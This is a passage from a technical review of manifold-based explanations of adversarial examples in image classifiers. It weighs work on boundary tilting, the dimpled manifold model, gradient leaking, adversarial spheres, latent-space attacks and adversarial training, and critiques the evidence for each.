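Marc Khoury and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), emphasise the codimension, the number of directions normal to the manifold. A higher codimension gives an attacker more ways to leave the manifold. In the linear example, the length of w_N grows with the square root of the codimension. With only 100 normal directions, that length would be 1, and moving off the manifold would be no more effective than moving along it. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, derive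 an explicit relationship between the gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension and the strength of attacks on and off the manifold.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also argued that adversarial training uses data inefficiently when the codimension is high. At best, it directly protects a ball of radius ε around each training image. At a point on the manifold ε/10 from the nearest training image, this ball extends about 0.995ε in the normal directions. With 10 normal directions, it covers 95% of the volume that an attack of length ε could reach by moving straight off the manifold, but with 3,052 it covers only about 0.00002%. A network can generalise beyond the volume that training covers directly. The leading entry on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of over 70%, even though the balls around its training images must cover a negligible part of the volume near the manifold.

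A high codimension doesn't by itself make a classifier fragile. Tanay and Griffin made two classes of 100-by-100 images. The left half was random noise in both, while the right half was black in one class and white in the other. These images lie in a subspace with 4,999 normal directions. A support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that maximizes the margin between classes, separated them perfectly. Its weights were nearly zero on the left half and equal across the right half, so changing its prediction meant turning the right half grey, which a person would also see. An SVM's weights have no component in the normal directions because they are always a combination of training inputs.

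They also enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplied the ambient dimension by about 50 but added very little information. The perturbation needed to fool 99% of the test digits grew from 4.6 to 31 in L2, roughly in proportion to the width of the image, so the change per pixel and the visibility of the attack stayed about the same. Extra dimensions matter only if the classifier gives them weight, and a theory based on codimension still needs to explain why it does.

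### Boundary tilting

Imagine a flat sheet of paper with one class on the left half and the other on the right. The decision boundary is a plane that cuts the sheet along its middle line. The plane can stand upright or lean until it is almost parallel to the paper without changing the label of any point on the sheet. But when it is almost parallel, it passes just above one half of the sheet and just below the other, so a small vertical step crosses it.

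Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting. They compare a linear classifier with one that assigns each image to the class whose average image is closest. The angle between the two classifiers' weight vectors, which they call the deviation angle, measures how strong the adversarial examples are, meaning how small a perturbation is enough to change the predicted class. The required perturbation is largest at 0° and can become arbitrarily small as the angle approaches 90°.

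A boundary can tilt a long way with little effect on accuracy. In one example, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary towards the low-variance direction from 9° to 81° changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the inputs, but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical input. The linear classifier with leftover weights is another example. Its weights have a tangent part of length 1 and a normal part of length 5.5, which gives a tilt of about 80°.

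Tanay and Griffin, however, attribute the tilt to a different cause, overfitting. To demonstrate this, they replaced 5% of their black-and-white images with pure noise. A regularised SVM made some training errors and had a deviation angle of about 3°. An unregularised one used faint accidental patterns to fit every training image, including the noise, and its angle was 87°. Its adversarial perturbations were barely visible and looked like random high-frequency noise, as they do for deep networks.

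On MNIST 3s and 7s, reducing the regularisation increased the angle from about 4° to 83°. The test error was lowest at an intermediate setting, so some tilt was useful and the rest was overfitting. The weights never tilted into directions in which the data don't vary, because those directions can't help to fit the data.

Regularisation also had to act on the right quantities. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled the data so that all directions had equal variance, a regularised SVM put most of its weight on directions in which the original images barely varied. Rounding errors had given some of these directions a tiny variance. The classifier misclassified only 1.5% of test digits, but a perturbation of length around 10⁻¹⁸ could change its prediction. Unlike ordinary networks, it was also sensitive to random perturbations.

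Tanay and Griffin suggested, only as a hypothesis, that deep networks undergo a nonlinear version of tilting, also due to overfitting. They based this on how similar the perturbations looked. The Squiggles experiment is difficult to reconcile with this hypothesis. That network saw each training image only once, and the program that drew the images made no labelling errors. The network had almost no opportunity to memorise accidental patterns, yet tiny attacks still fooled it. Tilting can still describe the shape of its boundary, but overfitting probably isn't the cause.

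### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues proposed that tilting is a convenient way to fit the data even without overfitting. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, training starts with a fast "clinging" phase, in which the decision boundary moves very close to the whole image manifold and runs almost parallel to it. In a slower "dimpling" phase, the boundary then develops shallow bulges that pass below the training examples of one class and above those of the other.

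Shamir and colleagues illustrate this with clusters of red and blue points arranged in a chessboard pattern on a flat two-dimensional manifold halfway up a three-dimensional cube. The network they trained learned a nearly horizontal boundary that dips under each red cluster and bulges over each blue one, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between clusters.

Their explanation for the clinging phase starts with a random boundary that passes well above part of the manifold, so the network labels every point below it "blue". The red points there are misclassified and push the boundary down, while the blue points are already correct and don't push it. Where the boundary starts below the manifold, the blue points push it up, so in both cases it moves towards the manifold. There, a steep change in the output perpendicular to the manifold lets the network separate neighbouring clusters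 with very shallow dimples, which are easier to learn than sharp walls.

In this model, every cat photograph has "pseudo-images" across the nearby boundary that the network would label as guacamole. An attack moves the cat image a tiny distance off the manifold, while real pictures of guacamole are far away along it. This explains why perturbations are small and don't look like the target class. In the same model, adversarial training adds correctly labeled attacked images a little above and below the manifold, so the boundary needs deeper dimples to get around them.

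The argument for the clinging phase treats the boundary as a sheet that each example can push directly, but training changes weights, which can have a different effect. Melamed and colleagues analysed two-layer networks trained on data in a flat subspace. In these networks, training can change which hidden neurons are active, but it can't change the part of their weights perpendicular to the subspace. The large perpendicular slope therefore comes from the initialisation, whereas the dimpled manifold model says that networks develop it because it helps them learn. Both explanations could be true of different networks, since a curved manifold lets training change weights in more directions than a flat one does.

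The projection experiments by Shamir and colleagues do not establish the dimpled manifold model, because a linear classifier with no dimples would produce almost the same measurements. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, still treated the model as a hypothesis that needed a firmer mathematical basis.

### Networks trained on mislabelled attacks

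Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), described an experiment that any explanation needs to accommodate. In the simplified version that Shamir and colleagues give, it has three steps:

1. Train a network to distinguish cats from guacamole.
2. Turn every training image into an adversarial example, so that the network labels the cats "guacamole" and the guacamole "cat".
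3. Train a new network from scratch on these images only, with the wrong labels as if they were correct.

Every label in the new training set looks wrong to a person, yet a network trained on it correctly labelled a significant fraction of unmodified test images.

Ilyas and colleagues explained this in terms of features, which they define as any measurable properties of an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct class, and a useful feature is non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse that correlation. An attack on a cat photograph would add faint but real signs of guacamole, such as a texture that people don't notice. The new network learns these signs from the attacked cats and later finds them in genuine pictures of guacamole. The two-class result also implies that the faint features can outweigh the visible ones, since every training image had the visible shape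 of the class opposite to its label.

If leftover weights were the whole explanation, the experiment would have given the opposite result. In the linear example above, an attack that takes an output from 2 to −2 moves the input about 0.7 in a direction that depends mostly on the first classifier's random initial weights, while the contribution of w_T only falls from 2 to about 1.9. A new classifier trained on such inputs would learn this random direction, which is useless on clean images because they have no component along it. Along the data, it would learn the labels in reverse, so it would mislabel most clean images. If the experiment worked on real photographs, the directions that attacks use can't be arbitrary leftovers of one network's initialisation.

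Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation that doesn't rely on faint signs of the class. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below each cat and ε above each guacamole. The attack moves cats down by 2ε and guacamole up by 2ε. The second network's boundary first closely follows this warped manifold, then forms dimples that pass ε above the lowered cats, which are now labeled "guacamole", and ε below the raised guacamole. At these points the second boundary is in the same position as the first, so an unmodified cat lies above it, on the "cat" side.

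The explanation is consistent, but it depends on the second network's dimples having nearly the right depth. A flat boundary at the original height of the manifold would separate the attacked images perfectly, with a larger margin of 2ε and no dimples. Clean images would then lie exactly on the boundary, and the network could only classify them at chance. A central claim of the model is also that networks tend to learn gently curved boundaries, so the explanation is incomplete without a reason for the second network to bend its boundary when a flat one would suffice.

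A flat boundary could classify clean images if real cats were, on average, slightly higher than real guacamole. Height would then be what Ilyas and colleagues call a non-robust feature, one that correlates with the class but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Shamir and colleagues say their account doesn't necessarily contradict the features account, but they object that it is unclear what makes some features more robust than others. The height example suggests that a feature is fragile if the classes differ by only a small distance along it.

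### Gradient leaking and small-scale features

Li and colleagues developed this idea in 2020 using the example of a manifold shaped like a sheet with small waves. Points above a horizontal plane belong to one class and those below it to the other. The plane separates the classes perfectly and is easy to learn, but every point is very close to it. A more robust boundary would follow the waves and cut the sheet at right angles, but its shape would be much more complicated. They call the height of the waves a small-scale feature, and conjecture that networks use such features when the features are easy to learn and predict the class well.

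Their "gradient leaking" hypothesis is that a trained classifier's gradient has a much smaller component tangent to the manifold than normal to it. To test this, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, and measured the share of the gradient's squared length in the top-ranked directions. These directions only approximate the manifold's tangent space, since one fixed subspace can't follow a curved surface.

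On CIFAR-10, they tracked this share through the training of two networks. The share was low before training, peaked after the first epoch (one pass through the training data), and then declined. This suggests that networks first learn from large-scale features and later rely more on small-scale ones, which improve accuracy but reduce robustness. Leftover weights don't easily explain this pattern, because they would matter most at the start. The pattern also fits poorly with a fast clinging phase, unless that phase comes after the first epoch.

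They then compared eight networks on ImageNet, using the 400 directions that contain 90% of the squared length of the images. The four ordinary networks had between 1.1% and 2.1% of their gradient's squared length in these directions, compared with about 15% for two adversarially trained networks. A random direction in a standard 224-by-224 ImageNet image would have about 0.3%. The ordinary networks' gradients are therefore more concentrated in the main directions of variation than chance would predict, although far less than the images are. This means "leaking" describes these networks accurately when they are compared with an ideal classifier rather than a random one.

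Across the eight networks, the square root of the share explained 94% of the variation in robustness, measured as the average length of a successful L2 attack, compared with 90% for gradient length. Much of this fit comes from the two adversarially trained networks, which had by far the highest share and robustness. Recomputing the figure from the published values without them gives about 60%, which is very uncertain because only six networks remain.

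As a defence, Li and colleagues used PCA to remove the small-scale variation from the training images, then added random noise in the directions they had removed. A network trained on these images can't learn from small-scale features, and training with the noise makes it ignore them. The average successful perturbation became two to three times longer under an iterative L2 attack. This improvement fits the hypothesis, but noise also makes networks less sensitive in general, as in the Squiggles experiment. Networks trained this way would need testing against attacks such as AutoAttack before we could trust the size of the gain.

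### Slow learning in low-variance directions

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*. They also define on-manifold directions as those in which the data vary a lot and off-manifold directions as those in which the data vary little. They argue that networks are fragile because they learn too little from the off-manifold directions, where the classes may be easier to tell apart.

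This differs from the strict manifold picture, in which directions normal to the manifold contain no data and so no information. Their "off-manifold" features are real properties of natural images, and a test image that differs only in such a feature is still natural. So their results bear on why networks are fragile in certain directions, but not on whether an attacked image has left the data distribution.

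The cause is the step size in gradient descent, which must be small enough for the direction where the loss curves most sharply, or training becomes unstable. The loss curves more sharply for weights on high-variance inputs, so those inputs limit the step size. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the data in a high- and a low-variance direction, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/σ₁², while the curvature in the low-variance direction is proportional to σ₂². Each step then removes only about σ₂²/σ₁² of the remaining error in the low-variance direction. If σ₁ is 100 times σ₂, that direction takes about 10,000 times as many steps to learn. As σ₂ approaches zero, the weights in that direction effectively stop changing, as in the linear subspace example.

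An earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024), has theorems to this effect for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks. The paper presents the number of steps as a minimum, but the proof puts an upper limit on the error after a given number of steps, which shows that this many steps are enough, not that they are needed. The idea itself is sound, since the slow rate is exact for a simple quadratic loss.

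If the high-variance directions separate the classes completely, the low-variance directions, which the network learns slowly, don't matter. If the classes overlap in a fraction ν of cases, a network that has learned only the high-variance directions can reduce its loss to roughly ν · log 2. With 1% overlap, that is about 0.007, low enough that training looks finished. The preprint calls this an "illusion of convergence". It explains that adversarial training helps because perturbed images vary more in the low-variance directions, which speeds up learning there.

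The theory predicts that a network becomes more robust if ordinary training continues. The preprint tested this on small convolutional networks, using Adam either alone or with KFAC, a method that estimates the curvature of the loss and takes larger steps where the loss is flat. The results below come from training without adversarial examples.

| Dataset | Training | L-infinity budget | Accuracy under PGD |
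|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adam with KFAC, up to 1,000 epochs | 0.3 | about 80% |
| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) | Adam with KFAC, up to 1,000 epochs | 0.3 | about 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adam, 4,000 epochs | 8/255 | about 60% |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack kept rising long after the training loss had come close to zero at about 10 epochs, and it rose faster with KFAC. For comparison, the preprint cites earlier results of 3.5% on MNIST for ordinary training with the same budget and 47.04% on CIFAR-10 for a network with adversarial training. Limited hardware prevented a test of KFAC on CIFAR-10. Longer training brought no improvement in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the activity inside each layer during training.

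The figure of 60% would be remarkable for a small network that was not trained on attacked images, but the attack is too weak to support it. PGD took steps of 2/255, and the number of steps was the budget divided by the step size, rounded down. On CIFAR-10 that gave four steps, just enough to get from the original image to the edge of the budget. A budget of 0.3 gave 38 steps. The preprint reports no results for any other attack.

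Very long training also creates the conditions in which PGD is least reliable. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, it can reduce the cross-entropy loss further by making its logits larger. After thousands of epochs, they may be so large that the gradient rounds to zero and PGD fails. If batch normalisation slowed this growth, that could also explain why it removed the gains. The preprint attributes that result to batch-normalised networks tending to place their boundaries differently. Running AutoAttack on the same networks would help separate these explanations, because it includes a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits and an attack that uses no gradients.

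If the robustness is real, it is a problem for Li and colleagues, who found that further training made networks rely more on small-scale features and expected this to make them less robust. The two accounts can both be right if low-variance features differ in how far apart they place the classes. Suppose the images of each class vary by only 0.01 along some direction. If the class averages are 0.02 apart, a tiny perturbation can cross the gap, so a network that relies on this feature is fragile. If they are 5 apart, the feature is both accurate and robust. Neither group measured these distances for the features its networks learned.

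## Adversarial examples that stay on the manifold

The explanations above all concern how a network behaves just off the data manifold. If adversarial examples succeed only because they leave the manifold, an attack that has to stay on it should fail. A clean test needs data for which we know the exact manifold and the true label of every point on it.

### Errors on a sphere

Gilmer and colleagues built such a dataset in *Adversarial Spheres*. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. The true label depends only on the distance from the centre, so an attack that keeps this distance fixed can't change the label.

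"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network with two hidden layers trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space. The network classified 20 million new points without error, but a modified PGD attack still found points it misclassified. After every step, the attack rescales the point to its original distance from the centre, which puts it back on its sphere. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

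These errors are on the manifold and inside the support, where the density is the same as everywhere else on the sphere. So a network can have adversarial examples that don't leave the manifold. But the number of dimensions matters. In 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error levelled off at about 0.7, and in fewer than 100 dimensions the attack found no errors, although some may exist.

A simpler network shows how such errors can escape notice. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

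α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The network is right about every point on both spheres only if all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. If one coefficient is greater than 1, the inner sphere sticks out of the ellipsoid along that axis. At a random point, though, all 500 coordinates contribute a little, so wrong coefficients mostly average out. An attack can instead move the point towards the axes with the worst coefficients. After training on a million examples, well over half of the coefficients were outside the range, but the estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower. With a fresh supply of examples throughout training, the same network reached a perfect solution, so these errors come from limited data and are not inherent in the task.

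### The bound on the distance to an error

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that any classifier with a given error rate on the inner sphere must have errors close to most points. If the error rate is μ, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed variable exceeds with probability μ.

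The proof asks how to place the errors as far as possible from typical points. The best arrangement is to gather them all in one round cap at a pole. In n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the sphere is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.045 for n = 500. A cap that holds 0.1% of the sphere must therefore begin 3.09 standard deviations from the equator, or 3.09 × 0.045 ≈ 0.14. Most points are very near the equator, so a typical point is about 0.14 radii from an error. Any other arrangement of the same number of errors would put them closer on average. (The proof in the appendix has an additional factor of √2, which would give 0.20, but simulated caps match the figure of 0.14.)

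The distance to the errors grows only slowly as the error rate falls. Doubling it from 0.14 to 0.28 would require an error rate of about one in 3 billion. Sixty trained networks of three designs came close to the bound whenever they made enough errors to measure. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that a classifier can become more robust on this dataset only by making fewer errors, and that adversarial examples have no identifying characteristic that a detector could use.

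### From spheres to images

Unlike the manifold of natural images, the sphere has almost as many dimensions as the space around it. In 500-dimensional space it is a 499-dimensional surface, so the n in the bound is essentially the intrinsic dimension. On a 20-dimensional sphere, which matches the estimated dimension of a CIFAR-10 class, an error rate of 0.1% allows the nearest error to be about 0.66 radii from a typical point. Two random points are typically 1.41 radii apart, so reaching an error could mean going almost halfway to an unrelated image. With 128 dimensions, the size of the autoencoder code in the CIFAR-10 projection experiments, the distance to the nearest error would be 0.27 radii. The theorem therefore gives a strong reason to expect on-manifold adversarial examples only if the intrinsic dimension of images is much higher than 20.

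How close errors must be also depends on the shape of the data. A sphere extends equally in all directions, while most of the variation in MNIST digits is in about 100 of the 784 dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues took the direction in which the digits vary most and treated the 1% of images farthest along it as errors. The average L2 distance to this set was 6.59, compared with 1.3 to the nearest error of an ordinary convolutional network that misclassified 0.7% of digits, so the geometry of MNIST doesn't force errors to be as close as the network's were. An adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues misclassified more digits, 1.4%, but its errors were about 5.0 away. That figure could be too high, because the attack may have missed closer errors, but robustness and error rate aren't linked on MNIST as they are on the sphere.

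### Searching a generator's latent space

For real images, researchers confine the search with a generator, a network G that turns a short latent code into an image. An encoder first finds the code z for the original image. The attack then looks for a small change ζ to this code that makes the classifier f assign the new image the wrong label:

maximise loss(f(G(z + ζ)), y), subject to ‖ζ‖ ≤ η

Here y is the correct label and η is the budget. Gradients pass back through the generator to the code, so PGD works as usual, and every image it produces is on the generator's model of the manifold. In *On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent*, Mahler, Berry and colleagues (2023) instead reconstruct each class's manifold from the distances between its training images, without a generator. The reconstruction provides the manifold's tangent directions and a way to project a perturbed image back onto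 it.

Stutz and colleagues attacked latent codes on FONTS, EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, a set of face photographs. They found on-manifold adversarial examples on all four, but these were much harder to find than ordinary ones. The changes were easy to describe, such as moving, shearing, scaling or rotating a letter on FONTS, and elsewhere removing the tail of a handwritten "8" or the collar of a pullover.

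Stutz and colleagues gave both attacks an L-infinity budget of 0.3, but the budget applies to different quantities. In the ordinary attack, it limits the change to each pixel value, which lies between 0 and 1, while in the latent attack on the learned manifolds, it limits the change to each of ten code values between −2 and 2. How much a change in the code alters the image depends on the generator, and they note that ordinary attacks usually change the pixels less. Comparing the two attacks' success rates therefore doesn't show which directions are more dangerous.

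Whether the true label stays the same is also harder to establish, because a small change to a code could turn a "5" into a "6". Stutz and colleagues define an on-manifold adversarial example as one whose original class is still the most probable under the true data distribution. They tried to ensure this by training a separate generator for each class, so that the "5" generator would produce only images of a 5. This works if each generator is accurate and the classes don't overlap. But an untidy 4 can look like a 9, so an image can lie on the manifolds of both classes. When they used one generator for all classes, some attacks changed the image's true class even with a budget of 0.1.

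### Success rates of latent attacks

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to larger datasets in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They report that approximate on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The table gives their results as accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

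| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | Pixel attack | Latent attack | ImageNet: clean | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| On pixel attacks | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| On latent attacks | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% | 78.10% | 0.03% | 27.53% |
| On both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

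On ordinary networks, the latent attack was stronger only on CIFAR-10, by two percentage points. On MNIST it was weaker, leaving 10.74% accuracy compared with 3.92% for the pixel attack. The large differences were all on networks trained to withstand the pixel attack, so it is unsurprising that another attack did better there.

The budgets also weren't comparable. For CIFAR-10 they were 8/255 in pixel values and 0.1 in latent units, and for ImageNet they were 4/255 and 0.02. Xiao and colleagues chose the latent budgets based on the quality of the generated images, and acknowledge that these images can be far from the originals. The latent attack also starts from the generator's reconstruction of an image, which may itself cause some errors, so the fair baseline would be accuracy on reconstructions with no attack.

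They ran a second experiment that avoids these problems. Using PCA on the training images of each class, they restricted an L2 attack to either the 500 directions of greatest variation or the 500 of least variation, with the same budget for both. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 12% accuracy under the first attack, 22% under the second and 5.27% when the attack could use all 3,072 directions. High-variance directions were somewhat more useful to the attacker, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that gradients are more concentrated in such directions than expected by chance.

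But a step within those 500 directions can still leave the manifold. Suppose the manifold has 20 tangent directions at each image, all within the 500. A random step in the 500-dimensional space would have, on average, only 4% of its squared length along the manifold, so the "on-manifold" attack could still succeed mainly by leaving it.

The corresponding results for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network are hard to interpret. Its accuracy was 58.74% and 66.43% under attacks restricted to 1,000 directions, but 73.22% under an unrestricted attack. With equal budgets, an unrestricted attack should lower accuracy at least as much as a restricted one, so either the budgets differed or the unrestricted attack missed errors.

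### Are they just generalisation errors?

Stutz and colleagues argue that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, or mistakes on new data from the same distribution as the training data. These images have a non-zero probability of occurring naturally, so a large enough test set would contain them. On this view, on-manifold adversarial examples don't need a separate explanation, and the off-manifold hypothesis can still account for the rest.

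If the argument is right, more training data should make on-manifold attacks succeed less often, but not necessarily ordinary ones. Stutz and colleagues tested this by training networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the number of images grew, the test error and the success rate of latent attacks fell together, most clearly on FONTS and EMNIST. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed, and for one type of network it stayed near 100% whatever the test error was.

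The Squiggles experiment also supports the argument, because attacks on the latent code caused few errors, mostly on curves near the true class boundary. A test set would have shown fairly accurately how the network behaves on the manifold.

The ellipsoid network's errors on the spheres are generalisation errors by definition, but at an error rate of 10⁻¹¹, someone testing a thousand random points per second would wait about three years for the first one. The errors don't come from ambiguous inputs either, because every point on the inner sphere is exactly 0.3 from the outer sphere. Calling them generalisation errors doesn't explain why an attack finds one so close to almost every point. The spheres' high intrinsic dimension does, and the same could be true of images if their intrinsic dimension is high enough.

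The argument also depends on treating the manifold as the exact support of the data. With Gaussian sensor noise, the support is the whole space, so ordinary adversarial examples would count as generalisation errors too, and the distinction would disappear. It would be more useful to compare how often each kind of error occurs in natural data, which requires estimating its probability rather than just checking whether it is zero.

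### Normal risk and in-manifold risk

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, asked whether robustness in normal directions and robustness along the manifold together guarantee robustness overall. For a budget ε, they define

- the standard risk as the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack,
- the normal risk as the share for which a perturbation exactly perpendicular to the manifold, of length at most ε, produces the wrong label,
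- the in-manifold risk as the share with another point of the manifold within ε that the classifier does not give the original label, and
- the adversarial risk as the share for which any perturbation within ε produces the wrong label.

The adversarial risk can't be lower than any of the other three, since it allows all of their perturbations. For an upper bound, take an input x with an adversarial example x′ within ε, and let x″ be the point on the manifold closest to x′. Then x″ is within 2ε of x. Either the classifier gets x″ wrong, which counts towards the in-manifold risk at 2ε, or it gets x″ right and x′ is a normal adversarial example of x″. In the latter case x itself may have no normal adversarial example at all. The bound therefore needs a fourth term:

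adversarial risk(ε) ≤ standard risk + normal risk(ε) + in-manifold risk(2ε) + nearby normal risk(ε)

The nearby normal risk is the share of inputs that are safe from perturbations both along the manifold and normal to it, but that lie within 2ε of another point on the manifold that is not safe from normal perturbations. The bound holds for perturbation budgets below a limit that depends on the manifold's shape.

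An example shows how large the fourth term can be. The data lie on a line segment of length 1 in the plane, and all have the same label. The decision boundary runs at a distance of 1 above and below the segment, except at n narrow notches, each 1/n² wide, where it comes within ε/2 of the segment. The classifier is right everywhere on the segment, so the standard and in-manifold risks are zero. Only points inside a notch have a normal adversarial example, so the normal risk is n × 1/n² = 1/n.

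With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, the normal risk is 1%. But the gaps between notches are less than 0.01 wide, so from any point on the segment an attacker can move sideways to a notch and up 0.05 to the boundary. This diagonal step is about 0.051 long, well within the budget of 0.1, so the adversarial risk is 100%.

The abstract says that the adversarial risk can be non-zero even when the normal and in-manifold risks are both zero. The example doesn't quite show this, because its normal risk only approaches zero as n grows. A second part of the theorem rules out the abstract's claim by proving that if the normal risk is exactly zero, the adversarial risk is at most the standard risk plus the in-manifold risk at 2ε. This guarantee doesn't extend to a normal risk that is tiny but not zero.

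Zhang and colleagues suggest that training only against normal perturbations could improve robustness. Their experiments can't test this, because their definition of in-manifold risk includes neighbours whose true label is different. In one experiment, the data lie on a circle of radius 1 and the label changes at four points. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, an attacker can cross a label change from 8 × 0.1/6.28 ≈ 13% of the circle, and the measured adversarial risk was 12%. Nearly all of the risk thus came from inputs that an attacker could move into the other class. The perturbed inputs are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because their true label has changed. Training on normal perturbations left the risk at 12%, as one would expect.

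### Training on each kind of attack

Adversarial training on latent attacks has different effects from adversarial training on pixel attacks. When Stutz and colleagues trained networks on latent attacks, test error fell but robustness to ordinary attacks didn't change. Test error fell most on FONTS with few training images, less on EMNIST and hardly at all on Fashion-MNIST, where the generators were less accurate. Replacing the generator with worst-case shifts, rotations and similar changes restored the improvement on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Random changes to the latent code did not help, so the benefit came from finding the rare cases that the network got wrong.

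Training on ordinary attacks made the task harder, in their view because the network also has to learn about noise patterns off the manifold. On FONTS, this adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data as normal training to reach the same accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues' results in the table above show the same separation. Training on latent attacks left CIFAR-10 accuracy under the pixel attack at 3.21%, lower than with ordinary training. It raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.72% to 78.10% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 by almost 13 points, so latent training doesn't always help generalisation. Training on both attacks gave most of the protection that training on each one alone provided.

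They explain the separation with a model in which the data follow a normal distribution. Adversarial training then acts as if the data varied more than they do. In a direction where the true variance is λ, pixel attacks multiply it by

1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ))

where a larger L means a smaller budget. If Lλ is 1, the factor is about 2.6, and if Lλ is 100 it is only 1.02. Pixel attacks thus mainly widen the directions in which the data vary little. In latent space, one unit corresponds to about one standard deviation of the data in every direction, so latent attacks multiply all the variances on the manifold by the same factor and leave the off-manifold ones alone. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues found the corresponding pattern, with pixel-attack training increasing the smallest variances and latent-attack training the largest.

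Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, use the same division to explain why adversarial training affects image and language models differently. In an earlier version of the work, *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024), adversarial training raised robustness on CIFAR-10 by about 40% and lowered accuracy by 8%. For encoder language models such as BERT, which turn a text into numbers for tasks like classification, it raised robustness on a news dataset by 10% and accuracy by 1%. The proposed reason is that attacks on image models are mostly off-manifold, and training on them improves robustness, while attacks on encoders are more on-manifold, and training on them improves generalisation.

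To test this, the earlier version estimates the intrinsic dimension of the data at each layer from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first in half of all cases for points along a line, but only about once in a million in 20 dimensions. Dividing the estimate by the number of coordinates in the layer gives a normalised intrinsic dimension. This was low in the early layers and rose with depth in the three image models and in three decoder language models, which generate text (LLaMA-2, Vicuna and Mistral), but it started high and fell in two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa. The adversarial examples were farther from the main directions of the data in layers with a low normalised dimension.

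Random noise would follow the same pattern, because the share of a random perturbation's squared length that lies along the manifold is roughly equal to the normalised dimension. The measurements are consistent with the explanation, but they do not show that attacks point off the manifold more than random noise does. Images and text also differ in other ways that could affect adversarial training. For example, text is made of separate words, so an attacker can't change it by arbitrarily small amounts.

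The resulting method, SMAAT, perturbs the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension instead of the input. In encoders this was the last layer, and BERT's robustness on three text datasets rose by 8.6% to 28.8%. In image models and decoders it was the first layer, so in those models SMAAT is the same as standard adversarial training. Attacking the last layer also reduces computation, because gradients don't have to pass through the rest of the network. According to the 2024 version, SMAAT takes 25–33% of the GPU time of standard adversarial training, but the 2025 abstract describes a 25–33% reduction, which is a much smaller saving. The gain in robustness fits the theory, but moving the attack to the last layer changes more than the intrinsic dimension. Comparing layers at equal depth with different intrinsic dimensions would be a stricter test.

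### Gradients that follow the data

Adversarial training on pixels also changes how a network's gradients look when displayed as images. They resemble noise in an ordinary network but often highlight the object in a robust one. Repeatedly changing an image along a robust network's gradient can produce a crude picture of the target class. Srinivas and colleagues attribute these "perceptually aligned gradients" to off-manifold robustness, meaning that the network responds less to noise perpendicular to the manifold than to noise along it.

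They prove that for very small noise, this property is equivalent to having a gradient that lies mostly along the manifold. A small noise vector u changes the output by about (gradient · u). For Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the average squared change is σ² times the squared length of the gradient. Using only the normal part of the noise gives σ² times the squared length of the gradient's normal part. The share of the response that comes from off-manifold noise therefore equals the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length.

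Standard robustness methods penalise sensitivity in every direction, so it isn't obvious why they produce this difference. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the network must still fit the training data, which requires it to stay sensitive along the manifold. Nothing in the training data preserves its sensitivity in the normal directions, so the penalty reduces it. Weight decay shrinks w_N in the linear classifier for the same reason.

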